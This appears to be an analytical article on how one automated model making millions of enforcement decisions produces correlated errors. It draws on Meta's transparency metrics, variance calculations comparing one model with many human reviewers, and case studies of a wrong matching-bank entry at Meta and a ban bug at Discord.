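# Correlated errors when one model makes millions of enforcement decisions

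## How automated enforcement works and how its errors are counted

Automated enforcement is the use of software to judge whether someone has broken a rule and to apply the penalty. Social media companies use it to remove posts and ban accounts, employers use it to reject job applicants, and government agencies use it to flag people for fraud. In many of these settings, one model now makes decisions that thousands of people used to make separately. The model may make fewer mistakes than those people did, but its mistakes may also be correlated, meaning that they happen together more often than they would by chance. For example, the model can make many wrong decisions on the same day, or several about the same person.

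An enforcement action is a penalty under a rule, such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Most automated enforcement systems use a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category such as "violates the rule" or "does not". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a lot about how its classifiers work and how often its removals are wrong. Its platforms are so large that a small error rate affects millions of people.

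### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a filing under European Union law, lists the tools that check posts on Facebook. Rate limits stop accounts that post or act too quickly, as bots typically do. Matching tools compare posted images and videos with a matching bank, a stored set of digital fingerprints of forbidden images and videos, and Meta typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to an entry. Classifiers cover violations that nobody has catalogued yet.

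A classifier produces a score that estimates how likely a post is to violate a particular policy. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system that deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to human reviewers. The second system needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. A platform might delete every post that scores above 0.95 and send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to reviewers.

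How often a person reviews a post before it is removed depends heavily on the rule. Between January and June 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary posts, comments and similar items from Facebook in the European Union, and automation accounted for 19.3 million of them, or 81%. The automated share was above 99% for spam but 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters more. Software also carried out 105.4 million of the 108.7 million account terminations, or 97%, nearly all of them under the policy on account integrity.

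After a removal, the author receives a notice and can ask for another review. Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million such complaints about removed content in those six months, and Meta restored 786,034 items. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint from an affected user on Facebook or Instagram. A user who loses may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Meta also restores some posts without an appeal when it finds its own mistakes, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts these restorations too.

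### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive is an enforcement action against someone or something that broke no rule. A false negative is a violation that the system does not act on. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. The table gives invented but plausible results for a single classifier at different thresholds, on a platform that receives one million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule.

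| Threshold | Posts removed | Violations among them | False positives | False negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14,500 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 65.5% |
| 0.80 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 | 7,200 | 7,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 97.2% |

Every row uses the same model. The two kinds of error trade off because the scores of harmless and harmful posts overlap. A joke between friends and a real threat can both score 0.85, so any threshold that allows the joke also allows the threat. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model, one whose scores for harmless and harmful posts overlap less.

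Matching tools require the same choice. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a third copy in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose match removes all three, including the accurate one, while a strict match misses the screenshot.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence" before removing content (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved the number of mistakes in the United States after raising its confidence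 thresholds, switching off the automated systems that made too many errors, and adding further layers of review in some cases.

Some of that improvement came from removing less. Meta reported fewer removals across a range of policy areas, and a system that acts less often makes fewer wrongful removals even if its precision stays the same. But prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Social Media Today made the same criticism of the figures for the third quarter of 2025, pointing to a 20% drop in proactive action on bullying and harassment. The criticism is fair to a point, because precision doesn't measure false negatives and so needs to be read alongside prevalence.

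The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, and it is easy to confuse with an error rate. In the middle row of the table, 1,000 of the 10,000 removals are false positives. If 400 of the wrongly treated authors appeal, along with 600 authors who did break the rule, and reviewers restore 350 posts, all of them harmless, the overturn rate is 35%, although only 10% of removals were wrong. The other 650 harmless posts stay down. Facebook's actual figures for the EU are similar, with restorations at about 35% of complaints and about 3% of removals. These percentages are imprecise because complaints can concern removals from an earlier period.

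Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of all automated actions, appealed or not, that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta describes it as only a rough indicator of accuracy, because it includes some reversals that did not correct errors and misses errors that were never reversed.

### Meta's move to language models

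Until recently, the classifiers in this pipeline were mostly narrow models, each trained for a task such as spotting nudity, and human reviewers handled much of what the models could not. Meta has been replacing both with large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Early in 2025, it was testing language models trained on its rules and using them to remove posts from reviewers' queues when the posts were very likely harmless. By December, Meta had reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that its newest models outperformed its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting celebrity impersonation, and that it planned to make the transition over the next few years.

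The plan became firmer in March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on the outside vendors that supply human moderators. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently outperformed existing systems in all of its tests. People would still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts.

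In the same statement, Meta reported early results in which its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation content as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. Another system found 5,000 attempted login scams a day that no review team had caught. User reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered around 80 languages.

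The *Financial Times* later reported a broader and more modest figure. According to heise online's summary of that report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models in Meta's internal tests made 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. By then the models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% for certain content types by the end of 2026. Meta rejects criticism from staff, who told the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models still blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance.

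Meta ran all these tests itself. Its March statement gives no sample sizes, breakdown by language or starting error rates. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell how many errors were avoided. A 13% reduction avoids 1.3 errors per 100 decisions if reviewers get 10 wrong, but only 0.26 if they get 2 wrong. The gap between a 60% improvement for sexual solicitation and a 13% average improvement suggests that results differ widely between policy areas and that the March examples were among the better ones.

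Meta tests each model by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers, and the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also notes. If the reviewers misread a slang term, a model trained on their decisions could repeat the misreading, and the test would score it as correct. Meta also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation. Neither outlet specifies which model produced the 13% figure, and if it was Gemini, the figure is weak evidence about Muse Spark's errors.

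Outside checks would settle some of these questions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the potential of Meta's plan to reduce wrongful removals. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the systems perform across cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

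### How Meta estimates precision

Meta cannot recheck every removal, so it uses samples to estimate the share that were true violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the procedure. Staff draw a sample of removed content in multiple languages, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. Meta then divides the estimated number of true violations by the estimated number of removals to get the precision, which it reports as a range with 95% confidence.

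That range accounts only for random sampling error. If a sample held 10,000 removals and labellers judged 9,100 of them correct, the standard error would be √(0.91 × 0.09 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, and the range would run from roughly 90.4% to 91.6%. If all the labellers shared a misunderstanding, the true figure could be well outside that range. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

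Meta's first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both numbers are correct, but the second is small mainly because most posts don't come close to breaking a rule. The first is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed, and it means that about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram. Facebook's precision had barely changed, while the wrongful share of Instagram's removals had fallen by about a third.

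Over the same half-year, Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Fewer violations at steady precision would be expected from a better model rather than a lower threshold. But Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall may come from the change in measurement.

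Percentages also don't show how many people are affected. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. These counts are consistent with Meta's percentages. At an error rate of about 10%, 36.5 million mistakes imply about 365 million removals on Facebook that quarter, and Meta removes hundreds of millions of items there for spam alone. Together, the two platforms averaged around 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

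Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company calculates such counts by estimating precision for each type of violation, applying the estimate to the number of removals of that type, and adding up the results. Separate estimates matter because most removals are for spam. Suppose a platform makes 300 million spam removals at 95% precision and 8 million removals for violence at 70%. Overall precision is then about 94%, which obscures the fact that three in ten removals for violence were wrong.

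### What the average leaves out

A quarterly average doesn't show when errors happened. If a platform makes 10 million removals in 90 days and 900,000 are wrongful, its precision is 91%. The errors could be spread evenly at 10,000 a day, or there could be 5,000 a day for 89 days and 455,000 on the remaining day. A random sample from the whole quarter gives the same precision in both cases, and someone would see the burst only by sorting the labelled sample by date.

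The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. Those 900,000 removals might affect 900,000 people who lose one post each, or 90,000 people who lose ten each. Meta's overturn rates for Facebook posts suggest how uneven the distribution can be. They range from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1% and English at 10.7%. The gap is only a rough guide to accuracy, because users in some languages may appeal more. All 24 languages in the table are above the overall rate of 4.1%, so the overall figure must include many rarely reversed decisions that the table leaves out.

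Meta's error measures also don't account for severity. Meta defines both precision and false-positive volume in terms of pieces of content, so a deleted comment counts as much as a deleted business video. Neither definition mentions account suspensions, the penalty behind the wave of complaints in 2025 and 2026.

An average error rate does not distinguish many small causes from one large one. A classifier that misjudges 50,000 unrelated jokes adds as much to the false-positive count as a matching bank with one wrong entry that removes 50,000 copies of a harmless picture. Meta disclosed one event with a single cause, a bug that more than doubled false positives for what it called a "very brief period" in late 2025, but only in a sentence of explanation beside the statistics. Labelling removals one at a time as right or wrong would not have revealed a common cause. Finding one requires recording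 which tool, version and matching-bank entry produced each removal, and then counting the mistakes by source.

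## Why one judge's errors vary more than a thousand judges' errors

Suppose a platform makes a million enforcement decisions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. It can expect 10,000 errors a month whether a thousand reviewers share the work or one model does all of it. If the reviewers err independently of one another, their total will stay close to 10,000 almost every month. Because the model's errors are correlated, its total could be around 9,000 for years and then jump to 109,000 in one month, with the same long-run average.

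### The variance formula

For each of n decisions, let X equal 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The number of errors is then the sum of the X's. If every decision has the same probability p of being wrong, the expected number of errors is np. The variance is the average squared distance between the actual number of errors and np. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is measured in errors.

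The variance of a sum has two parts. Each decision contributes its own variance, p(1−p), and there are n decisions. Each pair of decisions also contributes a covariance, ρp(1−p), where ρ is the error correlation: 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two decisions are always right or wrong together. There are n(n−1) pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Adding the two parts gives a formula that Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, apply to yes-or-no events such as loan defaults:

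variance = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The part before the bracket, np(1−p), is the variance when errors are independent, and the bracket multiplies it. The bracket contains n−1 because each decision can go wrong together with n−1 others. A correlation too small to notice in a single pair can therefore account for most of the variance in a large system. At a 1% error rate with ρ = 0.01, knowing that one decision was wrong raises the probability that another was wrong from 1% to just under 2%.

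### One million decisions

The table applies the formula to the platform's million decisions. All three rows have 10,000 expected errors.

| Who decides | Where ρ = 0.01 applies | Variance multiplier | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with independent errors | Nowhere | 1 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 reviewers, 1,000 cases each | Within each reviewer's own cases | about 11 | about 330 | about 91,000 |
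| One model | Across all cases | about 10,000 | about 9,950 | about 100 |

With independent errors, the variance is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900, so the standard deviation is about 100. In the second row, each reviewer's errors are correlated with one another, perhaps because some reviewers misread a rule, but not with other reviewers' errors. Each reviewer has 1,000 cases, so the variance is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. For the model, the multiplier is 1 + 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000, which makes the standard deviation nearly as large as the expected number of errors.

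The correlation is equally strong in both rows, but it links about 500 million pairs of decisions for the reviewers and about 500 billion for the model. Even if every reviewer were either always right or always wrong, their standard deviation would be only about 3,150. Halving the model's error rate to 0.5% halves the expected errors to 5,000, but at the same ρ the standard deviation falls only to about 7,050.

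Negative correlation, where one error makes another less likely, would help little. Kadane (2014) proves in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* that a correlation shared by all pairs cannot be lower than −1/(n−1), or about minus one millionth for a million decisions. At best, a correlation that small would remove the ordinary variation of about 100 errors.

The table's last column is n/[1 + (n−1)ρ], the number of independent decisions whose error rate would be equally hard to predict. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so the model's figure would stay at about 100 even with ten million decisions. Kohli (2026) used the same calculation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to show that a panel of nine AI models was worth about two independent votes. Medical researchers call the bracketed term in the variance formula the design effect and use it when they recruit patients in groups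 from the same clinics. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* cautions that design effects don't transfer easily between settings, because they depend on group size as well as the correlation.

An auditor could still measure last month's error rate precisely by checking a random sample of last month's decisions. But because the effective number is low, the result would be a poor guide to other months.

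Variation matters as well as the average because platforms have limited staff to correct mistakes, so each error can do more harm when there are many others. A team that can correct 15,000 errors a month would practically never fall behind on the thousand reviewers' errors, but a month with 109,000 errors would leave it with a backlog of 94,000.

### Rare common faults

A constant ρ is a simplification because it assigns the same correlation to errors on two nearly identical posts, judged a minute apart, as to errors on two unrelated posts in different languages. Hisakado and colleagues point to a more intuitive description, based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. In a very long series of interchangeable decisions, correlated errors are equivalent to independent errors at a rate that varies. In the example, the model's error rate would average 1%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage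 point.

Many patterns fit that description. The rate might drift a little every month. Or it might be 0.9% in 99 months out of 100 and 10.9% in the remaining month, when a common fault, such as a bad update or a wrong entry in a matching bank, spoils many decisions. That would mean about 9,000 errors in an ordinary month and 109,000 in the bad one, with the same mean and standard deviation as in the table. Hisakado and colleagues also describe an extreme version with a small chance that everything fails together. With the same mean and correlation, all million decisions would be wrong about once in 9,900 months. The error rate and ρ alone therefore don't determine how bad the worst month could be.

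Rare faults are also easy to miss in testing. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each month, there is an 89% chance that it won't occur during a one-year trial. The trial would then show an error rate of about 0.9%, slightly below the true long-run rate. Meta's comparisons of language models with human reviewers are limited in the same way, because they can measure ordinary accuracy but not the harm from a fault that hasn't happened yet.

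Banks use a similar model for losses from events such as system failures. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a common shock model in which each unit has its own loss events as well as events that affect every unit. If two units each average ten events a year, and one of those ten is shared, the correlation between their counts is 0.1. A more flexible version gives each unit its own probability of being affected by a shared event. That would suit a platform where a bad update might affect the classifier for nudity but not the one for spam.

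Errors can also share a cause outside the software. Large gatherings and seasonal shifts, for example, could make many innocent people look suspicious at the same time (Pollanen, 2025, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*). At a fixed error rate, bunched errors raise the chance of a very large number of false alerts but lower the chance of at least one, because more periods pass with no errors. Pollanen argues instead that the chance of at least one would rise.

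### Errors that cluster on one person

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people, and monthly totals barely show it. Suppose the million decisions concern 100,000 people, with ten decisions each. If errors are independent, about 9,560 people get at least one wrong decision, and only about 11 get three or more. If each person's ten decisions are instead either all correct or all wrong, the expected total is still 10,000 errors, but they fall on about 1,000 people, who get ten each. The standard deviation of the total rises only from about 100 to about 315, because each decision is correlated with just nine others.

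A bad update can wrongly penalise 100,000 people in an afternoon. The surge is obvious in the totals, even though each person is penalised only once.

Repeated errors usually have a lasting cause, such as a dialect or a routine that the system keeps misreading. In Pollanen's main example, a surveillance system checks 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person averages five matches and has a 0.0226% chance of being flagged, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. By the same calculation, someone whose routine produces an average of ten chance matches has about an 8% chance of being flagged, roughly 370 times higher. That person would face the same high risk every time the system ran.

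### How much human decision-makers differ

Human decision-makers often disagree far more than their employers realise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". According to *How noisy is your company?* in strategy+business, they asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgments would vary, and the median answer was 10%. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims.

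The outcome of a US asylum case can depend greatly on which judge hears it. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a report by the nonpartisan data research project TRAC, covers six years of decisions. Of the 50 San Francisco judges it compares, one denied 1.3% of asylum applications and another denied 91.6%. The government says it assigns cases randomly within each court, so the two judges should have seen roughly similar applicants, although some judges handle specialised caseloads, which could explain part of the gap. If each case has a right answer and both judges had the same mix of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 90 percentage points.

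Bail decisions have a related problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a comparison of judges with an algorithm that predicted defendants' risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

The evidence is thinner for content moderators. *Venire* (2024) identified only two studies that had tried to measure directly how often moderators disagree, both on large Reddit forums. Agreement can be low even on a narrow set of cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people assessed disputes between two AI models that had applied the same policy, and their agreement scored 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The number of "errors" in disputes like these depends partly on who labels them.

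Because judges differ, the errors within one judge's caseload are correlated. A very strict judge, for example, will tend to err in the same direction repeatedly. An applicant's outcome therefore depends partly on the chance of which judge hears the case. These differences have less effect on the national total, because strict and lenient judges partly offset each other.

### Why human errors are correlated too

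The example assumed that the thousand reviewers erred independently, but real reviewers work from the same rulebook, attend the same training and answer to the same managers. If the correlation between different reviewers' errors were 0.001, a tenth of the model's, the standard deviation of their total would rise from about 330 to about 3,160. That is still only a third of the model's figure, but it shows that the advantage of having many reviewers depends heavily on how independent they are.

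A shared rulebook makes decisions more consistent, as it should. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine–Israel conflict by Facebook's standards and by their own opinions. Their agreement, on a similar kappa scale, was 0.52 when they applied the standards and 0.37 when they relied on opinion. They also believed that about 12% of the posts they had found in violation should stay up. Those decisions were correct, because the posts did break the rules. But if people follow a rulebook against their own judgement, a badly worded instruction could lead many of them to make the same mistake.

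Immigration judges' decisions have moved together on a much larger scale. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), the asylum grant rate fell from over 50% earlier in President Biden's term to 32% at its end and 5.5% in June 2026. Turnover explains part of the fall, since only 43% of the judges deciding cases in fiscal 2026 had served before President Trump took office. But among the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021–2026, three-quarters denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

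Training and quotas may have contributed. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Law report that officials had told newly hired judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. Performance targets also required judges to hear four to six cases a day, up from about three. However, TRAC found in 2024 that pressure to work faster had widened the differences between decision-makers in other administrative courts.

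None of this proves that the additional denials were wrong. Policy and the mix of applicants also changed, and TRAC has no independent record of which applications deserved to succeed. The figures do show that hundreds of separate decision-makers can shift in the same direction, and that a steady total is weak evidence of independence. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) reports steady grant rates of 6.4%, 4.9% and 5.1% in the first three months of 2026, after years of decline.

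### The case for one consistent judge

A single model can treat like cases alike, which a thousand reviewers cannot. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) outlines Sunstein's argument that a system resembles a lottery when the result depends partly on which judge hears the case. This variation between judges, or noise, also "sets a ceiling about how accurate you can be", as Kahneman said in Relihan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*. If two reviewers give opposite answers to the same case, at least one must be wrong.

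*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans' did. The models were also more rigid. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a similar finding by the legal scholar Eric Posner in a war crimes case, where a sympathetic defendant swayed human judges at the margins but did not sway the AI. This consistency is an advantage if sympathy is irrelevant, but a weakness if the rule leaves out something that should count.

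Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Man and machine* covers a bail study in which a risk assessment tool's recommendations produced more false positives than human judges did on their own. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcomes they predict reflect it. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, agrees with much of Sunstein's theory but argues that its practical use depends on empirical and technical details. A consistent model applies any bias it has to every case, so its errors are correlated.

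The strongest practical argument for a single model is that its faults can be easier to repair. If 200 out of 1,000 reviewers misunderstand a slang term, the platform has to find and retrain each of them, and the decisions they got wrong may be hard to identify. If one model misunderstands it, engineers can correct the model, rerun it on old cases and reverse the affected decisions together. But they first have to discover the fault, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer doesn't produce the disagreements that reveal possible mistakes among reviewers.

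## How one fault produces thousands of wrongful actions

A shared fault keeps producing wrong decisions until someone finds and repairs it. Since 2022, platforms have confirmed several such faults, including a picture wrongly included in a matching bank, a bug in the code that applies penalties, and a detection system that flagged ordinary users.

Some of the resulting mistakes were classifier errors, in which a model labeled a case incorrectly. Others were software failures, in which a program did something its designers never intended, regardless of the model's output. A more accurate model reduces classifier errors but can't prevent bugs in the code that carries out the penalty. Both problems can also occur together, and companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell them apart.

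### A wrong entry in Meta's matching bank

In September 2020, while Colombians were protesting over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police, showing three uniformed figures beating a fourth who lay bleeding, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). The cartoon broke none of Facebook's rules, but Meta's software deleted it in January 2022 because it matched an image in a bank covering criminal organisations.

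The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), which overturned the removal, describes how the bank worked. Human reviewers choose the images, and Meta programs the bank to delete any match, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone if the banked images are harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan existing content. A scan of existing content would explain why Meta removed a 16-month-old comment with three views and no user reports.

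Two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank. The appeals allow a rough estimate of how often that check should have failed. Of the 215 users who appealed against the cartoon's removal, 210 won, so the appeal reviewers misjudged it about 2.3% of the time. If two reviewers erred independently at that rate, both would misjudge it about once in 1,850 attempts, which would still happen occasionally across many thousands of images. But the two reviewers may have made the same mistake for the same reason, such as taking the crest for a gang's emblem, in which case the second review added little protection. Meta attributed the cartoon's entry into the bank to a human reviewer's mistake, and the Board did not explain in its decision how the image passed the two-person check.

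The matching software worked correctly, since the posts did contain the banked image. The fault was the label that human reviewers had given the image. If they had made the same mistake on a single post, it would have removed one user's comment. Because the image was in the bank, the mistake applied to every copy the software found, so all of those decisions were wrong together, which is the extreme case of ρ = 1.

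Meta's reviewers then granted 210 appeals, each of which restored a post but left the image in the bank. Meta's system for flagging banked images that lead to many successful appeals alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal, but a month later Meta had still not taken the image out.

The user whose case reached the Oversight Board was one of the five who lost their appeals. Meta dropped the claim about criminal organisations but upheld the removal under its policy on violence and incitement, a decision it later conceded was also wrong. Users turn to the Board after Meta has rejected their appeal, so the fault came to light because Meta wrongly rejected this one. If all 215 appeals had succeeded, the only prompt for a correction would have been Meta's own alert, which had gone unanswered.

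Once the Board selected the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the strikes and feature limits that came with the removals. Meta also counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the number, on the grounds that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size. The 215 appeals therefore give only a minimum for the number of removals. Meta removed about 2,150 copies if one affected user in ten appealed, and about 21,500 if one in a hundred did.

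Meta also had no measure of how accurate its banks were for each policy, because it usually audited one bank at a time. The Board urged Meta to publish error rates by policy and to recheck any entry if many decisions based on it are overturned on appeal.

### False matches and a bug at Discord

Between May and early July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts after its software matched harmless pictures with known harmful material. At least one user reported being accused of sharing child sexual abuse material.

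Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes two ways the company searches for child sexual abuse images. The first is PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images. According to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, divides it into blocks, assigns each block a number and joins the numbers into a fingerprint. The software then measures the distance between two fingerprints, and the company sets how close they must be to count as a match. The second is a machine-learning model that compares what images depict, so it can also find abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

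Because both methods can produce false positives, Discord relied on people to check the matches. Forum user donn (2026) reproduced the company's full explanation in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. After a match, the software was supposed to pause the user's uploads while a member of the Trust & Safety team looked at the image, but a bug made it ban the account instead. Staff still reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug prevented the software from lifting the bans automatically.

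Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May onwards, plus about 200 over the weekend of 4–5 July. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the earlier group at about 8,000, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). He linked only the 200 weekend bans to grid-like pictures, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. The others involved different harmless images. Some coverage, including Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026), overstated the role of grids by attributing all 8,000 bans to pictures of chessboards and the like.

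That weekend attracted attention even though it wasn't unusually bad. It had about 100 bans a day, while the earlier bans averaged nearly 130 a day if the bug began on 1 May, and more if it began later that month. The most likely reason people noticed the weekend's bans is that the pictures looked alike. Minecraft players who had all posted similar screenshots could compare their cases, whereas someone who loses an account over a holiday photo can't tell that thousands of others are in the same position.

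Discord had expected and planned for false matches from its classifier, but an ordinary software bug turned them into bans. Without the bug, a false match would have briefly paused the user's uploads, and the 8,400 mistakes would probably have gone unreported. Staff reviewed the matches and, by Discord's account, reached the right answer, but their decisions had no effect on the bans and the users they cleared stayed locked out. This went on for up to two months, and Discord acknowledged that it should have caught the problem sooner.

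Discord said it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a community note, a correction written by users of X, disputed this beneath Discord's post. Discord did not say in its statement whether it had reported any of these users to the authorities. Under its 2023 procedure, it reports people only after staff confirm a match, so the users whom staff cleared should not have been reported. Discord also offered no compensation in the statement. Keverenge's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation* reports that Discord gave affected users three months of its paid subscription after an earlier wave of mistaken bans connected with the game Marvel Rivals.

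Dellinger noticed that Discord and Vishnevskiy avoided calling the system "AI", although many banned users did. It would be more useful to know which tool produced the false matches. If PhotoDNA's threshold was too loose, Discord could tighten it. If the newer model had learned to associate grids with abuse material, Discord might need to retrain it.

### Bugs and sudden suspensions at Meta and X

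A bug at Meta in late 2025 more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period". It may have caused far more wrongful actions than Discord's bug, although it received far less attention. Meta disclosed it in March 2026 and reported that the rate of mistakes had otherwise been steady that quarter. At the previous quarter's rate of about 570,000 wrongful removals a day, doubling false positives for one day would have added another 570,000, nearly seventy times the number of accounts in Discord's incident. That would have raised the quarter's total by only about 1%.

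The comparison is loose, since losing a post is usually much less serious than losing an account. The estimate could also be too high or too low, because "over 100%" sets only a minimum and the bug may have lasted an hour or a week. Meta gave no dates or counts, did not name the system that failed, and did not say whether people had reviewed any of the removals. Classifier errors may still have been involved, even though "bug" suggests an ordinary software failure, because a bug can corrupt the information a classifier receives.

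Improvements, like bugs, can shift many judgements at once. In the same report, Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views on Instagram. It attributed the apparent increase to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which had changed how they labelled the samples behind the estimate. An outside reader who saw only the two figures could easily have concluded that such content was really making up a larger share of views.

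The Facebook group suspensions of June 2025 were much more visible. Thousands of groups disappeared within about a week, according to Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch. They covered subjects such as parenting, pets, savings tips and mechanical keyboards, and some had millions of members. Meta blamed a "technical error" and said it had fixed the problem, and many administrators received notice that their groups would return within 48 hours. DTiNews' *Meta confirms mass suspension of Facebook groups due to technical error* reported that Meta had also confirmed suspensions in Vietnam, again without disclosing the cause.

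Nobody outside Meta knows how many groups it suspended. The press reports collected in the OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025) give figures from at least 50 to more than 10,000, partly because some outlets counted only the cases they had seen. The evidence also does not establish that an AI error caused the suspensions, as the entry's title states. One of the entry's AI-written summaries bases this claim largely on the fact that Facebook typically uses AI for moderation, and Meta has not confirmed it.

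The suspensions have more than one possible explanation. Meta accused some groups of terrorism or nudity in its notices, which could mean that a classifier misfired. But the groups had so little in common that the fault may have been unrelated to what their members posted. A threshold set far too low or a bug that attached penalties to the wrong groups would produce the same pattern. Meta has not said whether anyone reviewed the suspensions before they took effect.

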